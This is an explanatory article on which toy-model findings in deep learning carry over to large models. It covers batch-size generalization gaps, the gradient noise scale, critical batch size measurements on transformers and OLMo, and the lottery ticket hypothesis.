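# Toy-Model Findings in Deep Learning That Held in Large Models and Findings That Misled

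## What a toy model is and what counts as a check at scale

In neural network research, a toy model is a model, dataset or mathematical limit made simple enough to solve or inspect in full. In the sections below, "toy setting" means any of these. Researchers work in toy settings largely because large models take so much compute to train. If the training data grow in proportion to the model, the compute for a run grows with the square of the model's size, and Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Small-Scale Experiments* that one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with four million.

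Much of what people believe about how neural networks train was first found in settings like these. A finding carries over if it still holds when measured in a large model. The sections below cover the best-known findings in order of the year the small-scale result appeared, starting with work on batch size from 2016, and follow each one to its latest checks.

### How a network trains

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Most of them are weights, which are the entries of matrices. The input passes through a series of layers, and each layer multiplies what it receives by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function. The network's width is the number of units in a layer, and its depth is the number of layers.

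The loss is a number that measures how bad the network's predictions are. For a language model it is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, averaged over many positions. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A loss of 3.2 nats means the model gave the piece that came next a probability of about 4%, as a geometric mean over those positions.

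Training starts from random parameters θ and lowers the loss L by gradient descent. The gradient ∇L(θ) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and each step moves the parameters a little way against it:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

The step size η is the learning rate. Computing the gradient over the whole dataset at every step would take too much computation, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a random batch of examples. The batch size is the number of examples in the batch, and smaller batches give noisier estimates. Adam, the usual choice for language models, keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Each parameter therefore gets its own effective step size. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step, and AdamW is the version of Adam that does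 this separately from the gradient update. Hyperparameters are the settings a researcher picks before training, such as learning rate, batch size, weight decay, width and depth.

The choice of optimizer matters here because some toy results concern plain gradient descent on the full dataset, which nobody uses to train a large language model. *LLaMA* (2023) describes language models that Meta trained with AdamW on batches of 4 million tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), with a learning rate that fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. The 65-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 350,000 steps, which took about 21 days on 2,048 GPUs. Muon, an optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a whole, is now an alternative to Adam. In *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), training to a loss of 3.2 nats took about 2 billion more tokens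 with AdamW than with Muon, whether the model had 1, 2 or 4 billion parameters.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) stresses that an experimenter can record every weight, gradient and loss value during training. According to the paper, training is hard to understand because it is complex. The equations are known, but they have billions of interacting variables, and the data are hard to describe simply.

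### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the large models below are transformers. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which had 50,257 entries in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). The network turns each token into a vector, which starts the residual stream, a running total kept for each position in the text. Each later component takes the stream as input and adds its output back in. A transformer's width usually means the length of the vector at each position.

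The model alternates between attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Each attention layer has many heads working in parallel. A head scores the current and earlier positions for relevance, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the stream. Only the heads move information between positions. The MLP layer works on each position separately. It expands the vector, typically to four times its length, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back down. After the last layer, the model uses one more matrix to turn the stream into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

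In a layer of width d, the attention heads need four d × d matrices and the MLP needs two d × 4d matrices, for a total of 4d² + 8d² = 12d² weights. A model with n layers therefore has about 12nd² parameters, leaving out the vocabulary matrices. One of the small models that Kaplan and colleagues trained had two layers of width 128, or about 390,000 parameters by this formula. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers of width 1,600, or about 1.5 billion parameters. The largest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its open models, has 405 billion, roughly a million times as many as the two-layer model.

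### Many epochs or one pass

An epoch is one pass through the training set. Image classification experiments usually run for many epochs. A typical run on the CIFAR-10 benchmark, which has 50,000 small training images, lasts dozens or hundreds. Early language models were also trained for many epochs. Komatsuzaki (2019), in *One Epoch Is All You Need*, listed 100 for the first GPT and 40 for BERT, and argued that this was inefficient when more text was available. In his main test, he trained a 45-million-parameter transformer for 65,000 steps, either for ten epochs on 45 million tokens or for one epoch on 450 million different tokens. The one-epoch run took only 20,000 steps to match the best loss of the ten-epoch runs. Dropout, which switches off random units during training to discourage memorization, only slowed the one-epoch run.

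In single-pass training, every batch is new to the model, so its loss on the batch before the update is effectively a test loss, and there is little room for overfitting. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) describes test curves that closely follow training curves as the normal expectation at large scale. A network trained for many epochs on a small dataset may fit its training set perfectly and still do badly on new examples. Several well-known toy findings, including double descent and grokking, concern this gap between training and test performance. Checking whether they hold at scale requires finding out whether a large run has such a gap.

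The contrast has become less clean, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of public text and pretraining increasingly repeats data. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) already found that several epochs help, with diminishing returns. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, priced the repeats. They trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 epochs and compared each run with single-pass runs on fresh data. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after a critical number of epochs, which grows slowly with the training budget:

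critical epochs ≈ 2.7 × (training tokens per parameter)^0.24

They measured about four to five epochs for budgets of up to 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. A large run that repeats its data a few times still makes far fewer passes over it than the hundreds of epochs on CIFAR-10. However, the epoch measurements also come from small models, the largest of which, in a separate sweep, had 2 billion parameters.

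Repetition can also distort an experiment that doesn't seem to be about overfitting. Suppose a laboratory has 10 billion tokens of good mathematics and wants to know whether mathematics should make up a tenth of its training data. A trial run of 10 billion tokens would use 1 billion of them, once each. A full run of 1 trillion tokens would need 100 billion, so each token would appear ten times, and the best share may be quite different. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) identifies this as an overlooked reason why small data-mixture experiments mispredict large runs, and reports that holding the number of repeats fixed corrects the predictions.

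### Scaling laws

A scaling law is an empirical formula for how the loss of a family of models falls as model size, training data or training compute grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form as L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α), where C is any one of those three quantities, L∞ is a floor that scaling cannot get below, and α sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks. On logarithmic axes, the loss above the floor lies close to a straight line when plotted against C. Kaplan and colleagues fitted such laws, without a floor term, to models of between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. With plentiful data their exponent for model size was 0.076, so doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, and halving the loss would take roughly nine thousand times as many parameters. A two-variable version, L = L∞ + A/N^α + B/D^β, has one term for the number of parameters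 N and another for the number of training tokens D. Laboratories use it to decide how to split a fixed compute budget between a bigger model and more data.

### Ways to simplify, and kinds of claim

The findings below rely on three kinds of simplification. The first is to shrink the model, as Lourie and colleagues do with language models of four million parameters that train in under an hour on a single GPU. The second is to simplify the data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) replaces text with random walks on a random graph of about 8,000 nodes and 50,000 edges, and the network has to predict the next node. The network has only two layers, so this setting shrinks the model as well. Scaling laws appeared even though neither the graph nor the walks contain any power law, a result that would be hard to establish with English text. The third is to take a mathematical limit, most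 often that of infinite width, where individual units stop mattering and the equations describe only the population of units as a whole. Nobody can train an infinitely wide network, so the question is how closely networks of ordinary width resemble the limit.

Claims from toy settings fall into four kinds, and each kind needs a different check at scale.

1. A phenomenon is a pattern in the measurements. Double descent is one: test error falls, rises and falls again as the model grows. To check it, train a large model in the normal way and see whether the pattern is there.
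2. A mechanism is an account of what produces a pattern, for instance that a certain type of attention head copies text from earlier in the prompt. Seeing the pattern again in a large model is weak evidence for the account. Better evidence comes from disabling the part and watching whether the behaviour goes with it.
3. A quantitative rule predicts a number. In full-batch gradient descent with learning rate η, the largest curvature of the loss surface tends to rise to about 2/η and hover there. The check is to measure the curvature.
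4. A practical method is a recipe. The maximal update parametrization (μP) is a rule for scaling initial weights and learning rates with width, so that settings tuned on a small model also suit a large one. It passes if it saves compute or gives a better model on a run that somebody cares about.

Each section below identifies which of these it tests, because confirming or refuting one doesn't settle the others. A phenomenon can reappear in a large model with a different cause, and a method can succeed for reasons other than the theory that suggested it. For example, Lourie and colleagues think that many recipes for carrying hyperparameters from small models to large ones work reasonably well because large models are less sensitive to their hyperparameters anyway. If that is right, a successful transfer is weaker evidence for the theory behind the recipe than it seems.

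### What "at scale" means in the evidence

The developers of most of the strongest models sell access but keep the weights, training data and intermediate checkpoints private, so outsiders cannot measure the curvature of the loss or disable an attention head. The checks below therefore come mostly from open models of about 1 to 70 billion parameters, or from a laboratory's paper about its own runs, which few outsiders could afford to repeat. Researchers also use terms for model size loosely. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) applies "frontier-scale" to open models of around 70 billion parameters, such as Llama 3.3 70B, although the largest Llama 3 model is nearly six times that size.

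A gap of that size can matter. Meta's team tried finishing pretraining on a small amount of high-quality code and mathematics, a step they call annealing. This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's validation results by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, two mathematics benchmarks, but the gains at 405 billion parameters were negligible. The team attributes this to the larger model reasoning well enough without the extra practice. Testing only the smaller model would have led to the wrong conclusion about the larger one.

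Larger open models also tend to have less training data per parameter. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) includes a survey of 257 base models whose developers state both parameter and token counts. Among dense models, the median was about 6,800 tokens per parameter for those below 1 billion parameters, 1,040 for those between 1 and 10 billion, and 210 for those between 10 and 100 billion. Chinchilla, the 2022 model that set the usual benchmark for using compute efficiently, trained on 20. It is therefore hard to tell from finished models alone whether a trend across open models comes from size or from data per parameter.

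The small experiments themselves can also be flawed. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that as compute grows, parameters should grow much faster than data. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues, who built Chinchilla, concluded that the two should grow at the same rate. Later work traced much of the disagreement to choices that affect small models most, such as whether to count the vocabulary matrices and how carefully to tune. Lourie and colleagues attributed most of it to tuning. They found no scaling law with 4 randomly drawn hyperparameter settings per model size, and got an accurate one only with 256. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings landed within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. An effect that appears only in small models, or fails to appear in them, may therefore come from bad settings.

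But careful tuning doesn't remove the need for large runs. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law to independent samples of 128 runs on models with 4 to 34 million parameters, the curves agreed near the data but diverged further from it, because the estimated loss floor varied widely between samples.

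## Batch size: the generalization gap and the gradient noise scale (from 2016)

A training run on many processors usually splits each batch among them. Each processor computes the gradient on its share of the examples, the processors average their results, and the model takes one step. Doubling the number of processors therefore allows a batch twice as large in about the same time per step. This saves time only if the larger batch reduces the number of steps, and it is useful only if the final model is as good as before. In 2016, larger batches appeared to produce worse final models.

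### Small classifiers and sharp minima

In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016), Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues trained six small classifiers, two fully connected and four convolutional. They trained each one with batches of 256 examples and with batches of a tenth of the training set, which is 5,000 images for CIFAR-10 and about 72,000 samples for the speech dataset TIMIT. They used Adam, trained until the loss stopped improving, and repeated each experiment from five random starting points. Average training accuracy was above 98% at both batch sizes, but test accuracy was lower with the large batch for all six networks.

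| Network and data | Test accuracy, batch of 256 | Test accuracy, batch of 10% | Sharpness score, batch of 256 | Sharpness score, batch of 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected, MNIST digits | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT speech | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 29 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.7 | 925 |
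| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 30 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 13 | 422 |

Keskar and colleagues called this loss of test accuracy the generalization gap. (Confusingly, the same term often means the difference between one model's training and test performance.) Their explanation was about the shape of the loss surface where training ends. To get the sharpness score, they searched a tiny box around the final weights for the highest training loss f_max and compared it with the final loss f:

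sharpness score = 100 × (f_max − f) / (1 + f)

The score is an easily computed proxy for the largest curvature of the loss surface, which the later section on the edge of stability calls sharpness. Large-batch solutions scored about 9 to 220 times higher than small-batch ones. The proposed explanation is that the loss surface for new data looks like a slightly shifted copy of the surface for the training data. A small shift raises the loss only a little at the bottom of a wide valley, but a lot in a narrow one. The noise in small-batch gradients would push the weights out of narrow valleys until they settled in a wide one.

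One of their experiments fits this explanation. They trained with batches of 256 for 100 epochs, saved the weights after each epoch, and started a large-batch run from each of the 100 copies. Runs from early copies ended in sharp minima and tested poorly. Runs from later copies, apparently saved after small-batch noise had moved the weights into a wide valley, ended in flatter minima and tested better.

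But an appendix to the same paper contains evidence against sharpness as the cause. When the team also trained on randomly flipped, rotated and shifted images, the large-batch versions of the two deep convolutional networks overtook the small-batch ones in accuracy (90.26% against 89.82% on CIFAR-10, and 65.88% against 63.05% on CIFAR-100), even though their minima were still sharp, with sharpness scores of 469 and 271. Dinh and colleagues (2017) raised a more basic objection. In a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, you can multiply a unit's incoming weights by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. The network still computes the same function, but the curvature at that point can be made arbitrarily large. You therefore can't tell from raw curvature alone how well a network does on new data.

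### More steps, larger steps and fresh tuning

At a fixed number of epochs, a batch 32 times as large means a thirty-second as many weight updates. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, suspected that the missing updates were the real problem. Their main example was a 44-layer residual network (a convolutional network whose layers add their output to a running total, as a transformer's do) on CIFAR-10. A batch of 128 gave 92.83% validation accuracy and a batch of 4,096 gave 86.10%. They then changed the large-batch recipe one step at a time:

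- Raising the learning rate brought the accuracy to 89.30%.
- Changing batch normalization, a layer that rescales activations using their mean and spread over the batch, so that it used groups of 128 examples, brought it to 90.50%.
- Stretching the schedule so that the large-batch run took as many steps as the small-batch run brought it to 93.07%.

The full recipe matched or beat the small batch on five of Hoffer and colleagues' six small networks and fell short by 0.13 points on the other. Keskar's team had trained until the loss stopped improving, but more steps could still have helped. Hoffer's team found that a long stretch at a high learning rate kept improving the final model even while validation accuracy was flat, and the benefit only became visible after the learning rate dropped. A researcher who stops when validation accuracy levels off would miss this benefit.

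Because this remedy keeps the number of steps the same, a batch 32 times as large requires 32 times as many epochs, so extra processors save no time. Their result suggests that large batches do no inherent harm, but it gives no reason to use them.

In *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (2017), Goyal, Dollár and colleagues at Facebook trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, on ImageNet's 1.2 million training images. Training took 29 hours with batches of 256 on 8 GPUs, and one hour with batches of 8,192 on 256 GPUs, for the same number of epochs and with the same accuracy. They used a linear scaling rule, in which the learning rate grows by the same factor k as the batch. To justify it, they compared k small steps at learning rate η with one large step. The small steps move the weights by η times the sum of k batch gradients, while the large step moves them by its own learning rate times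 the average of those gradients. If the gradients hardly change over the k steps, the two movements agree only when the large step's learning rate is kη.

That assumption fails at the start of training, when the weights change quickly, so they added a warmup that raises the learning rate from η to kη in equal increments over the first five epochs. The assumption also fails when k is too large, and on ImageNet accuracy dropped quickly above a batch size of about 8,000. The limit is lower for some networks. *Large Batch Training of Convolutional Networks* (2017) reports that AlexNet, an older network without batch normalization, becomes hard to scale above a batch size of about 2,000 because training diverges at the higher learning rates.

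Hoffer and colleagues had instead raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, and found that linear scaling worked less well on CIFAR-10. The difference makes sense given what each team held fixed. An SGD step with learning rate η and batch size B has noise with covariance of about η²Σ/B, where Σ is the covariance of the gradients of single examples. Hoffer's team wanted the same number of steps, each as noisy as before, which requires η²/B to stay constant and so η ∝ √B. Goyal's team wanted one step to replace k of them. The noise covariance of k small steps adds up to about kη²Σ/B, and one step with learning rate kη and batch size kB has the same covariance, k²η²Σ/(kB). For plain SGD, linear scaling is therefore the natural rule at a fixed number of epochs, and square-root scaling at a fixed number of steps.

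Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018) ran the largest of these early studies, *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, and relied on neither rule. They trained 168,160 models on 35 workloads (combinations of network, dataset and training algorithm) and searched separately for the best learning rate, momentum (how much of the previous update carries over into the next) and schedule at every batch size. They found no evidence that larger batches make the final model worse on new data, though they warned that very large batches may need extra regularization. They attributed much of the earlier disagreement to differences in how other teams had tuned their runs and how long they had trained. No simple rule for the learning rate, including the linear rule, held across all workloads. In every workload, though, the number of steps needed to reach a target error fell in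 proportion to the batch size at first, then more slowly, and finally not at all.

This leaves little of the original claim. Large batches do produce worse small classifiers if the settings tuned for small batches are kept, as was normal in 2016. After retuning, the remaining drawback is that beyond some batch size, larger batches no longer reduce the number of training steps.

### Why a single pass changes the question

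In single-pass training, training and test loss are nearly equal, so any harm from a large batch appears in the training loss. The generalization question then becomes one of optimization speed, meaning how far the loss falls for a given number of tokens and how many steps that takes.

Hoffer's remedy of keeping the number of steps the same is also no longer available. With batches 32 times as large, the training data of the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA would last about 11,000 steps instead of 350,000. Training for all 350,000 steps would take about 45 trillion tokens.

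The pretraining studies below don't cover fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a small specialised dataset. The developer often goes through that dataset several times, and then training and test loss can separate again. Shallue's results suggest retuning the learning rate at every batch size before attributing a gap there to batch size.

### The gain from one noisy step

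If larger batches stop helping beyond some size, it is useful to know that size before paying for the run. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan, Amodei and the OpenAI Dota Team, 2018) derives an estimate of it from a simple model of a single training step.

Let G be the true gradient at the current weights θ, averaged over the whole data distribution. Let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes its curvature in every direction. The training run can't see G. It has g, the average gradient over a batch of B examples. On average g equals G, and its covariance is Σ/B. Approximate the loss near θ by a quadratic, and take a step of size ε against g:

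L(θ − εg) ≈ L(θ) − ε Gᵀg + ½ ε² gᵀHg

Now average over random batches. The middle term becomes ε|G|². The last term has a part from the signal and a part from the noise:

E[L(θ − εg)] ≈ L(θ) − ε|G|² + ½ ε² (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

Here tr(HΣ), the trace, adds up the noise over all directions, with each direction weighted by its curvature. Noise costs more where the loss surface is steeply curved, and a larger batch reduces this cost. To find the best step size, set the derivative with respect to ε to zero:

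ε_best = |G|² / (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

Putting this back in gives the expected drop in loss:

ΔL(B) = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B)

where ΔL_max = |G|⁴ / (2GᵀHG) is the drop from a step with no noise, and

B_noise = tr(HΣ) / (GᵀHG)

The gradient noise scale, B_noise, is the batch size at which a step makes half of the maximum possible progress. Doubling the batch size B nearly doubles the progress per step when B is far below B_noise, and changes almost nothing when B is far above it.

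The Hessian of a large network is too big to write down, so McCandlish and colleagues made one more assumption, which they called unrealistic: that the curvature is the same in every direction. H is then a multiple of the identity matrix and cancels, leaving

B_simple = tr(Σ) / |G|²

The gradient noise scale is the variance of the per-example gradients divided by the squared size of the average gradient, tr(Σ)/|G|², and measuring it takes almost no extra computation. The expected squared length of the gradient from a batch of size B is |G|² + tr(Σ)/B, so measuring it at two batch sizes gives two equations for the two unknowns, |G|² and tr(Σ). In a parallel run, the gradients on the individual processors serve as the small-batch gradients.

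### What a larger batch costs

The formula for one step gives a formula for a whole run. If each noisy step makes 1/(1 + B*/B) of the progress of a noise-free step, the run needs (1 + B*/B) times as many steps, where B* is a suitable average of the noise scale over training. The data used is the number of steps times the batch size. So

steps = S_min (1 + B*/B)
data = E_min (1 + B/B*)

where S_min is the fewest steps that any batch size could manage, E_min is the least data, and B* = E_min/S_min. McCandlish and colleagues defined the critical batch size as the value of B* that makes this curve fit a set of real training runs.

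At B = B*, a run takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum data. At B = 4B*, it takes 1.25 times the minimum steps and 5 times the minimum data. Suppose B* is 1,000 examples and S_min is 10,000 steps, so E_min is 10 million examples. Batches of 1,000 take 20,000 steps and 20 million examples, while batches of 4,000 take 12,500 steps and 50 million examples. The larger batch takes 37.5% fewer steps but uses 2.5 times as much data and computation.

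The derivation makes many assumptions that real training breaks. It looks only one step ahead, assumes the best possible step size, and treats the optimizer as SGD. The team therefore tested it directly. For each task, they tuned a constant learning rate at every batch size, fitted the trade-off curve to get the critical batch size, and compared that with B_simple measured during a single run. The curve fitted most tasks well. Some of the averages over training are below.

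| Task | Critical batch size | Noise scale B_simple |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST digits, images | 200 | 900 |
| SVHN house numbers, images | 500 | 4,000 |
| CIFAR-10, images | 900 | 2,000 |
| ImageNet, images | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce its input) on SVHN, images | 40 | 2 |
| Billion Word text, tokens | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Dota 2 video game, one against one, frames | 3,000,000 | 300,000 |

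The noise scale takes little compute to measure, and a single measurement does impressively well at predicting the rough batch size over a range from tens to millions. It is less useful for choosing the batch size of a particular run. It was 8 times too high for the SVHN classifier, 10 times too low for Dota and 20 times too low for the autoencoder, and McCandlish and colleagues had no explanation for why the error varied. The measurement also depends on the learning rate. When they cut the ratio of learning rate to batch size by a factor of 16 mid-run, the measured noise scale rose by a factor of 16, so a badly tuned run gives a misleading number.

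They also found that the noise scale grows during training, typically tenfold or more. This makes sense because the average gradient shrinks as the loss falls, while the differences between examples remain. Model size made little difference at a given loss, and larger models reached larger noise scales only because they reached lower losses. They checked this on LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, with 512, 1,024 and 2,048 units.

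All of the language evidence came from single-layer LSTMs like these, trained on sequences of 20 tokens. Two years later, OpenAI's report on GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion parameters, mentioned the noise scale. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) cites this as an example of developers using the noise scale in practice to estimate the critical batch size. This was a large extrapolation from one-layer networks, and several more years passed before anyone published a direct check on transformers with a billion parameters or more.

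### Measurements on transformers

In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) measured critical batch size by counting training steps instead of using the noise scale. They trained transformers of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters with Adam on C4, a large web-text dataset, and recorded how many steps each batch size needed to reach a target validation loss. They defined the critical batch size as the largest batch that needs at most 20% more steps than perfect scaling from a small batch would give. This is stricter than the older definition, under which a run at the critical batch size uses twice the minimum data, so the two papers' numbers aren't directly comparable.

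When they increased model size and data together at about 20 tokens per parameter, the critical batch size grew as

B* = 93.2 × N^0.47

with B* in sequences of 512 tokens and N in millions of parameters. That is about 750 sequences at 85 million parameters and 2,600 at 1.2 billion. When they held the data fixed at 3.072 billion tokens and increased only the model, the exponent fell to 0.087, and the same range of sizes took B* from about 910 to only 1,150. In a third test they kept a 302-million-parameter model and varied how long it trained, from 0.28 to 4 times the standard amount, and B* rose with the data. Making a model wider or deeper had about the same effect.

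The two patterns that McCandlish and colleagues saw in the critical batch size of LSTMs, weak dependence on model size and growth during training, also hold for transformers up to about a billion parameters. If the amount of training data matters much more than model size, someone planning a large run can get a fair estimate of its critical batch size from a small model trained on the same number of tokens. Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the weak dependence on size. In the infinite-width limit covered in the section on hyperparameter transfer, training stops depending on width, so the critical batch size should too.

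Merrill and colleagues tested models of up to 7 billion parameters, using OLMo 1B and 7B, open models whose data and intermediate checkpoints the Allen Institute for AI has published. Instead of launching many full runs, they used what they call branched training. They continued training from a checkpoint several times with different batch sizes, each k times a base of 1,024 documents of 4,096 tokens. Each branch trained on 2 billion tokens, with the learning rate multiplied by √k. The critical batch size at that checkpoint is the largest batch whose final loss is no more than 0.01 above that of any smaller batch.

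For both OLMo 1B and 7B, the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off around 4,096 documents, or about 17 million tokens. The two curves looked alike, which agrees with Zhang's result on model size. It is less clear whether the plateau agrees with Zhang's growth law, under which the critical batch size keeps rising roughly as the square root of the amount of data. The two studies barely overlap in training length, since Zhang's longest runs used about 24 billion tokens and OLMo 1B reached a critical batch size of 2,048 documents only by 168 billion.

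The method's 0.01 tolerance is arbitrary, as Merrill and colleagues say. Late in training, 2 billion tokens lower the loss only slightly at any batch size, so a branch that learns more slowly may still fall within the tolerance. They also applied one learning-rate rule to every branch instead of retuning for each one, so the result is the critical batch size under that rule.

These doubts are small compared with the gap they found for the noise scale. They used McCandlish's estimator at checkpoints throughout training, and for both models it gave values several orders of magnitude below the critical batch size found by branched training. For OLMo 7B, the noise scale also followed a different curve over time. A developer who trusted it would have chosen a batch far too small and needed many more steps than necessary.

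### Where the derivation breaks, and what Adam changes

Merrill and colleagues point to two assumptions. One is that the curvature is the same in every direction, which reduces B_noise to B_simple. A made-up case with two directions shows how much this can matter. The gradient noise has variance 1,000 in both. In the steep direction the curvature is 100 and the squared gradient is 1. In the flat direction the curvature is 1 and the squared gradient is 99. Then B_simple = 2,000/100 = 20, while B_noise = (100 × 1,000 + 1 × 1,000)/(100 × 1 + 1 × 99), or about 508. B_simple is too low by a factor of about 25 because most of the curvature-weighted noise is in the steep direction, where the gradient is small.

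The derivation also assumes SGD, which moves the weights along the batch gradient. Language models train with Adam, which rescales the gradient separately for each parameter. The relevant noise is then that of the rescaled gradient, which can be quite different. McCandlish and colleagues had tried measuring the noise scale on rescaled gradients and reported mixed results.

It isn't clear which assumption caused the mismatch, because Merrill and colleagues did not test them separately. Adam alone can't explain it, since the noise scale agreed well with the critical batch size for McCandlish's LSTMs and for an SVHN classifier, both trained with Adam. Something else about large transformers, possibly how uneven their curvature is, also seems to be needed to explain it.

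Adam also changes how the learning rate should grow with the batch. Suppose the batch is small enough that noise dominates the gradient. A parameter whose per-example gradient has standard deviation σ then has a typical batch gradient of about σ/√B, and this is what Adam divides by. Its average step in the true direction is therefore about

η G / (σ/√B) = η √B G/σ

At a fixed learning rate, Adam takes longer steps as the batch grows. With a batch four times as large, each step covers twice the distance, so the learning rate needs only to double for one step to replace four. This gives the square-root rule, η ∝ √B, for a fixed amount of data, by a different argument from Hoffer's. McCandlish and colleagues sketched this argument in an appendix, and Malladi and colleagues (2022) later derived the rule by modelling training as a stochastic differential equation, which treats it as continuous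 motion with random noise. In practice, McCandlish and colleagues found that the best learning rate for Adam and the similar optimizer RMSProp grew as B to a power between 0.5 and 1.0, depending on the task. One likely reason is that Adam averages squared gradients over about the last thousand steps, so the average lags when the noise changes.

Merrill and colleagues used the square-root rule to turn their measurements into a training method. If the critical batch size starts near zero and grows, the batch size should grow with it. They trained OLMo 1B on 608 billion tokens, starting with batches of 1,024 documents. They doubled the batch size at 168 billion tokens and again at 503 billion, multiplying the learning rate by √2 each time. They then lowered the learning rate to zero over a last phase of 50 billion tokens. They compared this batch-size warmup with two runs at fixed batch sizes.

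| Batch size (documents) | Loss after pretraining | Loss after the last phase | Loss on question-answering tasks after the last phase (bits per byte) | Steps saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,024 throughout | 2.6057 | 2.5486 | 0.9999 | 0% |
| Warmup from 1,024 to 4,096 | 2.5891 | 2.5433 | 1.0076 | 43% |
| 4,096 throughout | 2.5962 | 2.5506 | 1.0193 | 75% |

The warmup run took roughly 89,000 steps instead of 157,000 and ended with a slightly lower training loss. The evidence that warmup beats using the large batch from the start is weaker. The final training losses of all three runs are within 0.0073 of each other, less than the 0.01 difference that the same team had treated as a tie when measuring the critical batch size. The question-answering losses differ a little more, with the small batch best, warmup second and the large fixed batch worst.

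The 43% also depends on the length of the run, because a longer run spends a larger share of its training at the largest batch. OLMo 1B was originally trained on 4 trillion tokens. Over that many tokens, the same schedule would save about 70% of the steps, if the loss did not get worse.

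## Lottery tickets: small subnetworks that train as well as the whole (from 2018)

Pruning a network means setting some of its weights to zero and keeping them there. Researchers knew well before 2018 that they could prune more than 90% of a trained network's weights with almost no loss of accuracy, usually after a little more training. The common reason for training the large network first was that a sparse network, one in which most weights are zero, learns more slowly from a random start than the full network and ends up less accurate.

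Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, argued that some sparse subnetworks can train as well as the full network. Let θ₀ be the full network's random initial weights, and let m be a mask with a one for each weight to keep and a zero for each weight to remove. The full network, trained from θ₀, reaches its lowest validation loss at step j with test accuracy a. The subnetwork, trained from m ⊙ θ₀ (each weight multiplied by its mask entry), reaches its own lowest validation loss at step j′ with test accuracy a′. The hypothesis is that for some mask with few ones, j′ ≤ j and a′ ≥ a. Frankle and Carbin called such a subnetwork a winning ticket because its connections happened to draw good initial weights.

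Frankle and Carbin observed winning tickets in their experiments. They also conjectured, but did not test, that SGD picks out and trains a well-initialized subset of the weights, and that large networks are easier to train because they contain more such subsets. They hoped that developers could find the ticket early and train only that.

### Finding a ticket, and what it costs

Their procedure, iterative magnitude pruning, goes as follows.

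1. Initialize the network at random and save the initial weights.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove a fixed share of the remaining weights, typically the 20% with the smallest absolute values.
4. Reset every surviving weight to its saved initial value.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the network is as sparse as you want.

After n rounds of pruning 20% of the remaining weights, 0.8ⁿ of the weights are left, so ten rounds leave about 10.7%. Those ten rounds take ten training runs, and training the ticket itself takes an eleventh. If the hardware could skip every zero, compute would fall in proportion to the weights left, and the ten runs would use as much as 1 + 0.8 + … + 0.8⁹ ≈ 4.5 runs of the full network. Ordinary hardware multiplies by the zeros anyway, so the ten runs use close to ten full runs' worth of compute. For the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, which took 21 days to train on 2,048 GPUs,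 that would mean about seven months on the same GPUs before training the ticket could begin.

You can also prune once, straight to the target size. This one-shot version takes a single training run, but Frankle and Carbin found that it gives larger tickets than repeated pruning does.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The smallest network tested was a fully connected classifier for MNIST digits with 266,000 weights. With 21.1% of the weights left, the lottery ticket reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. With 13.5% left, its accuracy was more than 0.3 percentage points higher. It didn't fall back to the full network's speed and accuracy until only 3.6% of the weights were left.

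The important control kept the mask but drew new random initial weights. These re-drawn networks fell below the full network's accuracy once 21.1% of the weights remained, while the tickets did so only at 2.9%. The pattern of connections alone therefore did not explain the tickets' performance. Ticket weights also moved further during training than the other weights did, so they did not start out close to their final values.

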